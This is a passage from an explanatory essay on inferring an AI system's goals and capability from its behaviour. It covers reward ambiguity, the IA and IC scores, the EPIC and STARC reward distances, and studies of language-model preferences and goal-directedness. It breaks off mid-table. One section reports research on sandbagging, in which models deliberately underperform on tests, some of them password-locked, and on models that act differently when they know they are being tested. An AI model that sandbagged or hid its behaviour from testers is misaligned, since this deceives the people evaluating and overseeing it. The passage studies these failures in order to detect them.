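*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, an idea known as resource rationality. An observer who assumes this can infer goals even from failed plans, and the paper argues that, unlike a preference for simplicity, this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It seems to exclude the driver who fails perfectly, since someone short of time would not work so hard at losing. But it is still an assumption about planners, which is consistent with their conclusion that observers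 need one. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected to a version that explains seemingly irrational behaviour as a good use of limited thought in the environment where people evolved, because it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

### Could the simplest explanation be the right one?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that Occam's razor might be enough after all, because the correct pair might be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as possible, but they only conjecture that the correct pair is not. If Kokotajlo is right, the shortest program that reproduces a driver's behaviour would do so by representing what the driver wants and how the driver plans. The habit explanation includes all of the driver's behaviour, so its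 shortest program would have to contain this one and add a little more.

Kokotajlo accepted that human biases are complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the question is whether the correct explanation of it is more complicated than the shortest program that produces it.

He also thought that the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by laws that act on initial conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. This matches the habit explanation, and by the same reasoning it is almost as simple as the best physical theory. Yet few people would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

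Armstrong agreed in the comments that the proof about degenerate pairs had much stronger support than the conjecture, but he defended both. He argued that a reasonable explanation has to produce both the behaviour and a detailed account of where it goes wrong. He compared this to compressing files, where a file that unpacks into two complicated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into just the first, unless the second is easy to derive from the first. Kokotajlo answered that this assumed the point in dispute, because the biases might be easy to derive from the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that they might be, but took people's failure to find a simple method as evidence that they are not.

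They also disagreed about physics. Armstrong said that physicists want to predict events, so a perfect reasoner with infinite data could finish their work. But an observer who could predict everything a person did would still have to decide which parts of the behaviour were mistakes. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, which requires the right laws as well as the right predictions.

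Kokotajlo's objection is good against the conjecture but much weaker against the argument from minus signs. He thought that a search for the simplest explanation would never settle on a reversed pair, because it is just the correct pair with a pointless modification. But it is unclear which of the two is the modification. A program that picks the road with the highest score is about as long as one that picks the road with the lowest, and a list of scores is about as long with all its signs reversed. Which pair the search settles on may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. In physics, two theories that differ only by a pair of cancelling signs make the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one a physicist uses. It does matter for an AI that takes only the reward from a pair and maximises it, because the reward from the reversed pair would lead it to do the opposite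 of what the correct one would.

Another commenter argued that observers have better evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann allow, because people say things like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong answered that this is a speech act, and that an observer needs some way to know whether the speaker is telling the truth. An observer has the same problem with the driver who swears.

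Kokotajlo did not actually believe simplicity was enough. He expected the shortest program for a person's behaviour to have many components, with no neat division into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should serve and which it should try to improve on. Armstrong went further and said that the division is not a natural fact about the world. He treats people as planners with rewards because he wants to satisfy their preferences.

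### Learning the biases as well

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn someone's biases and preferences together if it made only a few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the AI already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

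They tested this on simulated people moving around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by small rewards nearby. Each type also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned how they planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

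| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn how people plan from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planning and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planning and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The last row is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since without a rational starting point nothing led the network to favour a reward function over its opposite.

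An exact model of how the perfectly rational people planned recovered 98% of the available reward, while the two learning methods recovered about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network as an approximate planner, and that better networks might change this. They had no data from real people. Both methods also need to assume that a person has the same biases in every task, which may not be true of real people.

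Another possible assumption is that people get better with practice. An observer who assumes this need not treat a new driver's early wrong turns as preferences, because they should become rarer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer could infer the reward that someone is still learning to pursue. In one version, the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero. In another, the learner's behaviour gradually becomes rational apart from random errors. The paper proves that some inference methods have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

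### When the agent is a machine

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences, but their proofs apply to any policy, including an AI system's. The theorems still hold however many tests developers run on the AI, because tests only reveal more of its policy, and the observer in the theorems already knows all of it. But developers have evidence besides behaviour, since they know the system's training objective and data and can examine the network itself.

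An appendix to the same paper shows how looking inside an agent can help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. It loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, and he is betting as if he does. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain her call.

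Now suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who can read the code can tell which version of Alice wants money.

This works only if the parts of the code mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might contain something else. A neural network doesn't label its variables, so researchers have to work out what its internal numbers represent. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, raised a similar question about people when he asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't without a function that took the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied only that he was about to publish a post on the subject.

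The difficulty varies between systems. A traditional chess program has one piece of code that scores positions and another that searches for good moves, so its reward and planner are separate parts of the program. A trained network may have no such parts, or it may have several that conflict, as the actor and critic did in the CoinRun agent.

The poker example also depends on what Alice believes about Bob's hand. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty behaviour leaves about an agent's whole model of the world, including its rewards and its beliefs about cause and effect. It aims to work out the range of actions the agent might take in a new situation, given that uncertainty. This may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know whether any of those actions would be dangerous.

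### The trouble with "perfect" inference

Hubinger's definition of intent alignment relies on the behavioural objective, which is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover from unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has unlimited data and still can't find a unique objective, so the objective that "perfect" IRL would recover depends on the assumptions made about the planner.

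If perfect IRL assumes that agents are fully rational, the capability part of Hubinger's decomposition disappears, because every agent is fully capable and every failure is a failure of alignment. A car that heads for the sea but ends up in a ditch in fog would be judged to have had the ditch as its goal. If perfect IRL instead allows for mistakes, someone has to decide what the agent's mistakes are before they can say what its objective is. A footnote to *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* explains that the optimal policy for the behavioural objective is supposed to show what an agent would do if it never made mistakes, but this doesn't remove the need to identify them first.

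*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the behavioural objective, defined as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover from a system's behaviour. The paper concedes that arguably any system has one, even a brick or a bottle cap. A reader objected that calling this definition "more formal" was misleading, because it didn't say whether perfect IRL allows for biases or how it chooses between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. One of the authors agreed.

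*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* considers using a system's mesa-objective instead, meaning the objective that its internal search uses. *Risks from Learned Optimization* holds that a system's internal workings completely determine this objective, so two systems could behave identically and have different ones. The change would avoid the theorems, but it would work only for systems that run a search, and researchers would still have to find the objective inside them.

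Hubinger's definitions can still work if developers state their assumption about planners. For the car, they might assume that it pursued its objective competently in its training conditions and that the objective didn't change afterwards. If it always reached the sea on clear days, then driving into the ditch was probably a mistake. The assumption is plausible, but the car's behaviour can't confirm it, because a car whose objective was to reach the sea in sunshine and a ditch in fog would behave the same way.

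### Low scores that may be deliberate

Developers test AI systems for dangerous abilities and choose safeguards partly based on the results. A low score may mean that a system lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and isn't using it. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. Sandbagging makes it hard to infer capability from behaviour, because a strong system that wants to do badly can give the same answers as a weak system that wants to do well. A high score is less ambiguous, since it shows that the system has the ability unless the answers leaked or the system found another way to cheat.

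*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below what a model can do, and the tester may not know what the model can do. One possible clue comes from psychologists' tests for faked memory loss and other impairments. On a multiple-choice test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows none of the answers should score about 25 by guessing. A guesser has less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 5 or lower, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

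*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models did not score below chance in the way the method requires, and instead tended to favour certain positions in the list of options, whichever answers were there. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), examined this pattern as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance, but cautioned that it might not catch a more sophisticated model. So although a score below chance is good evidence of hidden knowledge, a model that scores at chance may still be hiding what it knows.

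A tester can also read the model's written reasoning. *Propensities Please* counts a wrong answer as sandbagged only if a second AI model reads the full transcript, including the first model's reasoning, and judges the mistake deliberate. This uses more evidence than the score alone, but it assumes that the written reasoning is a fair guide to why the model gave its answer.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a more demanding test of detection in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five language models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A password restored those two models' full performance, so the researchers could confirm that the models had the ability. A second team had to find the two models without knowing the password.

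The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one of the underperforming models, and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as underperforming. The probes did better than methods that relied only on the models' answers, but they raised false alarms.

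The team then had up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored full performance in the models that had been holding back, which exposed the one the team had missed. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still got only two out of five right.

A rise in score after training can mean that the model had been holding back, or that the example taught it something. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, even though it is unreliable for detecting it. There is still no good way to tell whether the model was trying. The experiment was also small, and the researchers warn that training may restore performance more easily in models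 that were trained to underperform than in a model that holds back for reasons of its own.

Tests of motive have a further weakness if a model can tell when it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that IRL normally assumes that an agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is collecting data on it. A model that recognises tests can break this assumption, as the system in Bostrom's treacherous turn does, and a finite number of tests may not reveal this. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew the agent's whole policy, whereas a tester in this position knows only the part that applies to tests.

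## Measuring preference similarity and capability

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows what an agent does and has to work out what it wants. Sourbut and colleagues assume that the agent's utilities are already known, as well as its behaviour and the principal's utilities, and use all three to define two scores between 0 and 1.

They first list the properties that alignment and capability scores should have. Any level of alignment should be possible at any level of capability. Alignment should be perfect only if the two sets of preferences are identical, and zero only if they are exactly opposite. Rescaling or shifting a utility function should leave both scores unchanged.

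### From utilities to an alignment score

The score for the similarity of one principal's and one agent's preferences is called individual alignment, or IA. It takes three steps:

1. Centre each utility function by subtracting a constant. In their experiments the constant is the function's own average, so the centred utilities average zero.
2. Divide each centred function by its norm, a measure of its overall size. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squares.
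3. Subtract one result from the other, take the norm of the difference, halve it and subtract that from 1.

IA = 1 − ½ × norm(principal's scaled utilities − agent's scaled utilities)

Centring removes any added constant, and dividing removes any multiplier. Two functions of size 1 can be at most 2 apart, so halving the distance keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a passenger values three routes at 3, 2 and 1, and the car values them at 2, 3 and 1.

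| Route | Passenger | Car | Passenger, centred | Car, centred | Passenger, scaled | Car, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Hill road | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Motorway | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The scaled columns differ by 0.71 on the coast road, −0.71 on the hill road and 0 on the motorway. The norm of that difference is 1, so IA is 0.5.

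With these choices of constant and norm, IA depends only on ρ, the correlation between the two utility functions:

IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

The correlation in the example is also 0.5, but the two numbers usually differ.

| Correlation between the utilities | IA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.29 |
| −0.5 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0 |

An IA of 0.9 therefore requires almost perfect correlation, and an IA of 0.5 does not mean that the preferences are unrelated.

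If an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, its utilities are all equal, and centring turns them into zeros. Normalising these would mean dividing by zero, so Sourbut and colleagues leave them as they are. The distance to any principal who has preferences is then 1, and IA is 0.5. An indifferent agent therefore scores higher than one whose preferences are uncorrelated with the principal's.

It is not obvious that an indifferent agent should score higher than one whose preferences are uncorrelated with the principal's. Suppose a car wants only to take the hill road and doesn't care which of the other two it takes. Its utilities are uncorrelated with the passenger's, so its IA is 0.29. It takes the hill road, which is worth 2 to the passenger. An indifferent car that picks a route at random is also worth 2 to the passenger on average. The indifferent car could still deserve the higher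 score because it is easier to control, having no reason to resist an instruction to take the coast road. But its score of 0.5 comes from the rule for avoiding division by zero. If the car that wants the hill road cared about it a million times less, its IA would still be 0.29, and it would jump to 0.5 only when the preference disappeared completely. It is probably best to report indifferent agents separately.

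### Which outcomes should count

IA compares preferences over every possible outcome, including those that will probably never happen. Sourbut and colleagues reject counting only the outcomes that self-interested agents would actually bring about, because those outcomes depend partly on how capable the agents are. Under that approach, a change in an agent's skill would change its alignment score even if nobody's preferences had changed.

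Unlikely outcomes can also become likely. In an example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

If the utilities are again 3, 2 and 1, Gleave and colleagues' kind of agent has an IA of 0.5, the same as the car in the table, but the two go wrong in different situations. With every route open, the car takes the passenger's second choice, while the agent takes the first. With the coast road closed, the car takes the best remaining route, while the agent takes the worst. IA summarises disagreement over all the outcomes, so it can't be used to predict what will happen on a particular day.

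The score also depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose we add driving off a cliff, which the passenger and the car both value at −10. The correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and IA from 0.5 to 0.93, although the car still takes the hill road when the passenger wants the coast. Giving agreement about disasters this much influence may be reasonable if disasters are the main concern, but an IA score means little without a list of the outcomes and their weights.

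IA also depends on the choice of norm. To keep their two-car example simple, Sourbut and colleagues centre each utility function on the middle of its range and measure its size by its largest value. This gives one passenger and car an IA of 1/3 and the other pair 5/6. With average-centring and the Euclidean norm, the same utilities give 0.24 and 0.90, which keeps the order but widens the gap.

Measuring size by the largest value also breaks the paper's requirement that only exactly opposite preferences have an IA of 0. If a passenger's scaled utilities for three routes are 1, 0 and −1, a car with −1, 0 and 1 has the opposite preferences and an IA of 0. A car with −1, −1 and 1 also has an IA of 0, even though it is indifferent between the passenger's two favourite routes. Sourbut and colleagues therefore require a strictly convex norm, such as the Euclidean one.

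### Capability as a share of what was attainable

Sourbut and colleagues treat capability as the degree to which an agent achieves its objectives in a range of situations, whatever those objectives are. Their approach was inspired by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence. If they counted only success at the principal's goals, a skilled agent with the wrong goal would look incapable, and the score would partly measure alignment. They decided against counting an agent's options because having fewer options can be an advantage, for example when someone commits in advance to avoid temptation. They also decided against a measure based on computing time and memory.

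Individual capability, or IC, takes the other agents' behaviour as fixed and looks at the range between the worst and best results the agent could get by its own utilities. If the agent loses a share ε of that range, then:

IC = 1 − ε

The car that values the three routes at 2, 3 and 1 has an IC of 1 if it takes the hill road, 0.5 if it takes the coast road and 0 if it takes the motorway. The definition doesn't depend on why the car didn't take the route it values most.

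To have an IC of 0, the car would have to take its least favourite route every time, like the driver who fails perfectly in Armstrong and Mindermann's second explanation. That is more extreme than what people usually mean by incompetence. A car that picked its route at random would average 2 and have an IC of 0.5. An indifferent car has an IC of 1 whatever it does, because its best and worst results are the same.

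An IC score describes play in one game, although the idea behind IC refers to a range of situations. A car, for example, might score 1 on clear days and 0 in fog. Measuring what Hubinger calls capability robustness would require scores from many conditions.

### Two diagnoses of the same apples

Once we assign utilities to Christiano's assistant, who buys apples for a principal who prefers oranges, we can easily calculate the two scores.

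| The assistant's goal | IA | IC | What the principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 0 | 1 | Apples |
| What the principal wants | 1 | 0 | Apples |

If the assistant's goal is apples, its preferences are the opposite of the principal's and it has satisfied them completely. If its goal is whatever the principal wants, it shares the principal's preferences and has got the worst result by its own standard. The formulas can't determine which description is right, because they take the assistant's utility function as an input. Christiano would choose the second description for an assistant who is honestly mistaken.

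An IC of 0 seems harsh for an assistant that had good reason to expect apples to be welcome, but the score depends on how we describe the game. Suppose the assistant shops for many people, 70% of whom like apples and 30% oranges, and can't find out who likes which. If it always buys apples, it satisfies 70% of the people, which is the best it can do, so its IC is 1. If it can ask them, it could satisfy everyone, so always buying apples would give it an IC of 0.7. We therefore have to decide what information the agent could have obtained before we calculate its IC.

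### Estimating the scores from data

In practice nobody has a complete list of utilities, so Sourbut and colleagues tested how well an observer could estimate the scores from a limited sample of observations. Each one recorded what the agents did and how much utility every principal and agent got from it.

Alignment was simple to estimate: the observer calculated IA from the outcomes in the sample and ignored the rest. Capability was harder because the observer had to compare what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved, and an agent that always plays equally well may never show what other outcomes were possible.

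They dealt with this by assuming that no utility is negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. The observer can then divide the utility an agent got by the highest utility it was seen to get when the other agents acted the same way. The lowest such ratio is only an upper limit on IC, even with unlimited data. If our car takes the coast road, which it values at 2, when it could have had 3, the ratio is 0.67, but its true IC is 0.5. Adding 10 to all its utilities raises the ratio to 12/13, or 0.92, but leaves IC at 0.5.

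The researchers generated 100 random games, with about 10 to 10,000 outcomes each, and compared the estimates with the true scores. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. But the observer was told the agents' utilities for every outcome in the sample, information that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, so the result doesn't show that an AI system's preferences are easier to discover than its skill. Sourbut and colleagues restrict their conclusion to this set-up.

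### Distances between reward functions

Machine learning researchers have a similar problem when an AI system has learned a reward function from people and they want to know how close it is to the right one. They usually check by training an agent on the learned reward and watching what it does. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the agent does badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed to optimise it. The check therefore can't separate alignment from capability. Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

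Rewards that arrive step by step can differ in one more harmless way. Suppose developers pay a car for every kilometre it gets closer to the coast and charge it the same amount for every kilometre it moves away. Detours cancel out, so the best route doesn't change. In general, developers can give each state a value Φ and add this to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

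Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards. EPIC first removes any such addition, known as potential shaping, by adjusting each step's reward for the average rewards available from the states at either end. It then calculates the correlation between the two adjusted functions and converts it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Subtracting this distance from 1 gives the same formula as IA with the Euclidean norm.

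Comparing rewards directly can reveal differences that don't show up in behaviour. In one small grid, two rewards called Path and Cliff lead to the same best route when the agent always moves where it intends to. Their EPIC distance is still 0.27, because the best routes differ if the agent might slip. Under Cliff, the agent then does better by taking a small penalty and walking well away from the edge.

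EPIC also requires a choice of which steps to compare rewards on. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze, using steps from an agent that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They trained new agents on each reward and measured their returns under the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | Distance from true reward, random steps | Expert steps | Mixed steps | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
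|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons of paths | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned by inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned by inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
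| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances predicted the results well except for Mirage, a reward the researchers designed to defeat the method. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random agents rarely reach that spot and experts have no reason to go there, so Mirage looks almost identical to the true reward on their steps. But an agent trained on Mirage goes to that spot instead of the goal. Only the mixed steps exposed the problem. IA would have the same weakness if it gave almost no weight to the outcome that an agent secretly liked best.

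The two rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning show the reverse problem. The method trains an agent and a reward function together, and these agents did about as well in the original maze as agents trained on the true reward. But new agents trained on the finished rewards did badly, so the first agents' good behaviour was poor evidence of the rewards' quality.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) develops a family of distances between reward functions that account for how the environment works. Each is computed by removing differences that don't affect how the two rewards rank policies, scaling the results and measuring how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The paper also proves that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and that EPIC lacks this guarantee under the paper's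 definition of regret.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances between reward functions correlated with regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions each. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance using the same kind of norm. Changing the norm could make a much larger difference. When they kept EPIC's first stage but measured size and distance with norms based on the largest value, the correlation fell to 0.052.

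Estimates from samples can also be misleading. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers compared a reward with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was zero, but their estimate was 0.90. Their estimate for an exactly opposite reward was 1.71, so the estimates were inaccurate but ranked the two comparisons correctly. They think the error arose because their method adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. Estimating IA by a similar method might make perfectly aligned agents look misaligned.

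The choice of which steps to include involves a further trade-off. A distance needs broad coverage to catch a Mirage, but broad coverage also brings in steps for which nobody has a reliable reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a grid of 10 by 10 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between squares, but an agent that can only move to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. They designed their own distance for data in which most steps are missing. They consider STARC an improvement on EPIC, but one that takes a lot of computation because it has to estimate the long-term value of states.

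### Asking language models what they prefer

These distances compare two reward functions. A language model doesn't come with one, so researchers have to construct it from the model's answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

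They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own average μ and variance σ². The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the average for *x* is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

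Larger models had firmer and more consistent preferences. The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. If a person answered the same questions, one could in principle put both sets of fitted utilities into the formula for IA.

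This assumes that each model has one ranking and that its inconsistencies are noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption. If a model with a single noisy ranking picks *x* over *y* 70% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time, it should pick *x* over *z* at least 80% of the time. The choices of gpt-oss-20b in a set of moral dilemmas broke this rule in ways that sampling noise didn't explain. If a model switches between several rankings, its IA with the same principal may depend on which ranking is in use, and the fitted average may describe none of those rankings.

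Consistent answers may also have little to do with what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models and four subjects (religion, animals, countries and policy). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. Yet the paper reports that outcomes a model says it prefers can fail to work as incentives.

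*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead had models choose actions with uncertain results and estimated their preferences from those choices. The estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. They are therefore the better input for a measure of control, but, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, they depend on an assumption about how well the model chooses.

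The principal's preferences are no easier to measure. Some systems use a language model to turn a person's description of their wishes into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether such numbers could come from one stable dollar scale. If a model assigns $100 to one offer and $70 to another, it should also give $30 as the compensation for getting the second instead of the first. The judgments were not consistent, so an alignment score based on them could be low because the principal's preferences were measured poorly.

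### Ability and effort

IC combines being able to do something with bothering to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's own abilities − random result)

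Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model is able to reach 17 cm, and it builds a tower of 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is 0.5. If the best possible tower is 18 cm and the worst is 12 cm, the model's IC for this goal is 0.67. A model with poor abilities that did its best would have a goal-directedness of 1 but a lower IC.

The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights that accurately throughout the full task. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal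 height, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant text added.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and took no more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

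The scores differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what its abilities would have allowed. Models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of the models. The tests date from March and April 2025, so the individual scores are weak evidence about current systems.

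A model with a low score may still have been pursuing its own goals. The researchers tested only the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that preferred to finish quickly could have low goal-directedness towards the tower but an IC of 1 by its own utilities. The measure also relies on models trying hard in the short tests of ability. A sandbagging model that held back equally in the short tests and the full task could appear fully goal-directed.

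In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also note that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. They asked gpt-oss-20b to move to a goal square in fully visible grids of different sizes. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference. This pattern suggests that the model was pursuing the goal but found some grids too hard.

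Later tests included objects that might distract the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed but the key was left, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. The agent might have had a slight preference for keys, or it might have mistaken the key for a useful one, as the trained game-player that hoarded keys might have done.

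To look beyond behaviour, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal activations and used them to reconstruct a map of where the agent represented itself and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so researchers can judge a move against the agent's own map. If the agent walks away from the goal because its map puts the goal on the wrong side, it is mistaken about where the goal is, but if the map is right, it becomes more plausible that the agent is pursuing a different goal. The maps were coarse and came from one model in a very simple world, where the researchers knew exactly what to look for.

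## Whether control is a product, a sum or a joint condition

A principal who knew an agent's IA and IC would still need a rule for combining them. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* joins its two parts with "and": an agent with both intent alignment and capability robustness will behave acceptably. Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on the principal's regret that adds a term for misalignment to a term for lost capability. One could also multiply the two scores. The appeal is that multiplication works like "and" when 1 stands for true and 0 for false, since the product is 1 only if both statements are true.

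Hubinger's rule is the most cautious of the three because it covers only agents that meet both conditions. It doesn't help a principal choose between a well-meaning but clumsy agent and a skilled agent with slightly different aims, whereas a sum or a product would rank them.

### A sum that limits regret

Sourbut and colleagues prove their limit for any number of principals and agents. With one of each, the argument has three steps:

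1. Write the principal's regret in scaled utilities, multiplied by *m̂*, the size of the principal's centred utility function.
2. Replace the principal's scaled utilities with the agent's. At any one outcome the two differ by at most 2*K*(1 − IA), where *K* depends on the norm and can always be 1 for the Euclidean norm. Regret compares two outcomes, so the replacement changes it by at most 4*Km̂*(1 − IA).
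3. What remains is how much more the agent would have valued the principal's favourite outcome than the one it produced. The agent can't value that outcome more than its own favourite, so this gap is at most the share ε that it lost through lack of capability, times the range of its utilities. A factor *r*, the ratio of the sizes of the two utility functions, converts the gap into the principal's units.

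Together these give:

regret ≤ *r* × ε × (range of the agent's utilities) + 4*K* × *m̂* × (1 − IA)

In the example of the three routes, the passenger values the coast road, hill road and motorway at 3, 2 and 1, and the car values them at 2, 3 and 1. Both centred functions have size √2, both ranges are 2, and *r* is 1. With *K* = 1 the limit is:

regret ≤ 2ε + 5.66(1 − IA)

The passenger can't lose more than 2, so a limit is only useful if it is below 2. Even for a fully capable car, the formula gives such a limit only when IA is above about 0.65. This car has an IA of 0.5, for which the formula gives a limit of 2.83. Its actual regret is 1, because it takes the hill road.

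With only three routes, we can skip the formula and work out what a fully capable car might do at each level of alignment with this passenger.

| IA | Routes the car might take | Passenger's regret | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.74 | Coast | 0 | Up to 1.46 |
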